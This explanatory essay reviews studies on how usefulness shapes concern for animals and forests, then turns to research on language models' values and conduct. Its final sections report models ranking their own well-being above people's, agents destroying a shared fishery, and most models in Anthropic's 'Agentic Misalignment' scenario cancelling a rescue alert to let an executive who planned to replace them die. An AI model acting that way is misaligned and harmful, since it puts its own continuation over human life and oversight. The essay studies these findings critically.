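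Participants also rated how far the animal deserved moral treatment, but this result is weaker. The food groups gave slightly lower ratings, but a gap that large would turn up by chance in about one study in ten even if food made no difference. Bratanova and colleagues still conclude that food lowers moral concern indirectly, because people who thought the animal would suffer less also thought it deserved less. This is plausible, but people gave both ratings in one sitting, so someone who had already decided that the animal didn't matter much could have rated its suffering lower to match. Each group also had only about twenty people.

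### Roast lamb with rosemary

People who eat an animal have a further reason to see less of a mind in it. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) first asked Australian students to rate 32 animals for mental capacities such as fear, memory and planning. The 63 students who ate meat were less willing to eat animals they thought had more of a mind. The correlation was −0.42, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This doesn't show which comes first, since people may avoid eating animals that seem clever.

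In the second study, 66 meat-eaters rated the minds of a cow and a sheep, both pictured standing in grass. They read that the first animal would move to another paddock and the second would go to an abattoir and end up in a supermarket. They saw slightly less mind in the second animal.

In the third study, students rated a cow or a sheep and then spent twenty minutes on something else. Next, they wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets to the shops, with a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat in view. Half the students expected to taste the meat, and the other half expected to taste an apple. While the experimenter fetched plates, they rated the animal they had just written about. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the first two studies, but not the third, with 959 American meat-eaters.

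| Group | First animal's mind, out of 7 | Second animal's mind, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Second animal bound for the abattoir (Bastian and colleagues) | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| The same, with 959 people (Jacobs and colleagues) | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Essay on meat, expecting to eat meat | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Essay on meat, expecting to eat an apple | 4.40 | 4.38 |

In both the abattoir study and its replication, people always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, so their ratings might have dropped because they were tired or had started rating more harshly. The apple group makes this less likely, because those students also rated two animals and their ratings hardly changed. The third study is therefore more convincing than the abattoir study, but it still needs to be replicated.

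Bastian and colleagues attribute the results to discomfort. People like meat but dislike hurting animals, and seeing less mind in a cow eases that conflict. In the third study, students who lowered their ratings more also reported feeling slightly better. If this explanation is right, being useful can reduce the sympathy that would otherwise help protect a weaker being. An agent that didn't mind killing would have no discomfort to ease, but it would have no sympathy to lose either. Bratanova and colleagues suggest that the label "food" draws attention to tenderness and flavor and away from pain. Their explanation could apply to more kinds of agent, because any agent that attends mainly to what a job requires could overlook pain in the same way.

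The effects are small, at most about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and none of the participants decided what happened to an animal. The effects may also be temporary. Students who thought a little less of sheep with a plate of lamb in front of them may have returned to their usual opinion by the next morning. Bastian and colleagues suspect that farmers and butchers, who deal with such animals every day, permanently come to see them as relatively mindless, but they didn't test this.

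Persuading people that animals have rich minds might not help the animals much. Jacobs and colleagues confirmed that people are less willing to eat the animals in which they see more mind. But people who saw more mind in animals generally were about as willing to eat them as people who saw less (a correlation of −0.06).

### Aramis the jaguar and Zyko the arapaima

Colléony, Clayton and colleagues (2016), in *Human preferences for species conservation*, studied 10,066 people who "adopted" animals at a Paris zoo between December 2013 and February 2015. Adopters chose from a list of 29 named animals and received small benefits such as a newsletter. They gave as much as they liked to support conservation, about €613,000 in total. Nobody assigned the animals at random, so this wasn't an experiment, but it recorded what people did with their own money rather than just what they said about animals.

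How endangered a species was had no detectable effect on how many people chose to adopt it or how much they gave, but its charisma did affect the choice. Colléony and colleagues measured charisma by how often people in France searched for the animal on Google, which measures interest and may miss some of an animal's charm. Aramis the jaguar and Adeline the giraffe together received more than a quarter of all adoptions. Zyko, an arapaima (a large South American fish), had 26 adopters.

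Zyko's name also put him at a disadvantage, because the zoo's website listed the animals alphabetically and people tended to pick from the top of the page. But being near the top wasn't enough by itself. Azufel, a greater bamboo lemur, was near the top and belongs to a critically endangered species, yet the jaguar had more than four times as many adopters.

People who chose less charismatic animals gave slightly more each on average, perhaps because they were more committed. Zyko's adopters gave about €73 each and the jaguar's about €60, but the tarantula's gave only about €40. All the characteristics in the statistical model together explained just 0.2% of the differences in what people gave. The total an animal raised depended far more on how many adopters it had, and the jaguar raised 47 times as much as the fish.

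This helps to explain how people can pay to protect animals they like and still neglect the ones most in need. It doesn't prove that they don't care about extinction. Papworth and Curtin (2022), in *Information about conservation status is more important than species appearance*, asked Americans online to choose between real animals and between imaginary ones. Looks were linked to people's choices only among the real animals, but in both cases people preferred to help small and declining populations. So some of the jaguar's advantage may come from the stories and pictures people grew up with, which an unfamiliar being would lack however handsome it was. The survey showed people the conservation information directly, while the Paris zoo gave each species' status on its website, where visitors in a hurry may not have read it.

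### Paying people to keep trees

If using an animal for food can reduce people's concern for it, paying people to protect a forest might also reduce their concern for the forest. A farmer who looks after a wood because she loves it may start to think of it as a source of income, then cut it down when the payments stop. Economists call this "crowding out". When a payment strengthens the motives a person already had, they call it "crowding in".

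Rode, Gómez-Baggethun and Krause (2015), in *Motivation crowding by economic incentives in conservation policy*, reviewed 18 studies and found evidence that incentives can weaken people's existing motivation to conserve (crowding out) and, to a lesser extent, strengthen it (crowding in). They warned that the studies were hard to compare, and that researchers often didn't know how motivated people had been before they were paid. An earlier version, *Economic incentives for biodiversity conservation* (2013), describes how a payment could do harm. People may resent feeling controlled, or take the offer as a sign that nobody trusts them. Their neighbors can no longer tell whether they are acting out of kindness or for money. But people may also take a payment as recognition, or as a signal that society values what they do.

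Later evidence is more reassuring. Duke University's *Even When Payments for Ecosystem Services (PES) Work* describes an experiment in which people divided imaginary land between crops and forest over several rounds. Some received a temporary payment for conserving forest in the middle rounds. After it stopped, they conserved no less than people who had never received it, and perhaps slightly more. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined 16 experiments of this general kind, with a total of 2,894 farmers and other people who live off natural resources. Payments increased conservation while they lasted, and afterwards it didn't, on average, fall below its earlier level. Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, which summarizes the analysis, points out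 that many of the experiments were short and took place in controlled settings. People's own motivation to conserve might still weaken over years of payments.

In a longer trial in Uganda, forest owners in randomly chosen villages could earn money for two years by keeping their trees and planting native ones. Six years after the last payment, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues offered 753 landowners a choice of six packages of native and eucalyptus seedlings (*Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, 2023). Eucalyptus grows fast and pays sooner but is harder on soil and groundwater. Native trees made up about 61% of the seedlings owners chose in villages where payments had been offered and 58% in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

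So the money doesn't seem to have weakened people's wish to plant native trees. But the researchers chose seedlings as their test partly because forest ownership had fallen rapidly since the scheme began, and some of the landowners had no forest left.

These findings are consistent with the ones about meat. The Ugandan scheme paid people to keep something alive, so both money and affection gave them reason to protect it. A person eating lamb benefits from the animal's death and so has a reason to explain away any affection for it. A working animal such as a donkey may therefore keep more of its owner's sympathy than a sheep does, though none of these experiments involved working animals.

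### Asking a language model whom it would save

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions about which of two beings matters more. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described two possible outcomes, such as some number of people in one country surviving an illness and a different number surviving in another country, and asked the model which it preferred. From many such choices they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the model favors it.

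Larger models gave more consistent answers, with fewer circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A). Some of these preferences were unpleasant. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also ranked the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AI systems above that of certain people.

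The ten-to-one figure sounds like a strong prejudice, but it depends on how the model responds to numbers as well as to nationalities. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N people from a group has the form

U = a ln N + b

Here a measures how much the number of people matters, and b how much the model favors the group. If two groups have the same a, but b is 1 higher for the favored group, one life in that group is worth e^(1/a) lives in the other. That is about 2.7 lives if a is 1, but about 55 if a is 0.25, even though the model favors the group by the same amount. So a model whose preferences barely change between ten people and a hundred will appear to place very little value on some lives. People have a similar weakness. In a well-known American survey, they offered to pay about as much to save 200,000 birds from oil ponds as to save 2,000.

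Another problem is that the model had to pick one option. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent, but it still had no option to answer that all lives are equal. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that leading models' answers to questions about values changed considerably with the format of the question. However, random answers wouldn't fit a single scale, and the larger models' answers fit one fairly well. The models probably have some stable leanings, but there is little reason to trust the exact exchange rates.

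In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė and colleagues tested language models with 1,003 items about statements that discriminate by species. The models usually recognized the discrimination but seldom condemned it. When they had to choose between saving one human and saving several animals, they chose the human more often than human participants did.

The models may have favored humans because of their greater mental capacities. When the descriptions gave a human and an animal equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human. When the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. The researchers treat this interpretation as tentative. If it is right, a far more capable system that kept the same rule would rank itself above people, just as it would rank people above chickens.

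The models were also more willing to defend harm to farm animals than to other animals, much like the people in the meat studies. They presumably learned this distinction from human writing. *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) took a more practical approach, using 1,850 questions from Reddit and 2,500 artificial ones that combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. A language model judged whether each answer made harm to animals more or less likely. Scores differed considerably between models and between animals. But the test measures the advice a chatbot gives people about treating animals, and the chatbot gives up nothing by recommending kindness.

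Developers also train these systems to put human safety first. A chatbot's answer that it would save a child before a hundred sheep is some evidence that the training worked on questions of this kind, but not that intelligent machines come to value people without such training.

### A shared lake and a locked server room

Simulations let researchers observe what models do as well as what they say. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues gave five AI agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. Together, the agents could therefore have caught 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons were left, the fishery collapsed permanently.

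Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake. Even the best model kept fish in it for a simulated year in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents wiped out the fish because they failed to work out the consequences or to hold one another to a limit, not because it was profitable. By Clark's rule, an owner would have to be absurdly impatient to profit from wiping out a stock that doubles every month. Newer models may well do better, but the result is still a warning to anyone who relies on being needed, because an agent can destroy something it needs by mistake. However, the five agents were equals, and none had to decide whether to feed a weaker one.

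The AI company Anthropic came closer to that situation in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one version, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. The model could cancel an automatic alert that would have brought help. A majority of the models were willing to do so, although such models usually answer, when asked, that human life comes first.

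Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived, and the models may have suspected that nobody was really in the room. The scenario also gave them a reason to get rid of this particular man, which most people wouldn't give a much more capable agent. None of these experiments gave a model both control of the food, water and energy that a human population needs and something to gain by using them differently.
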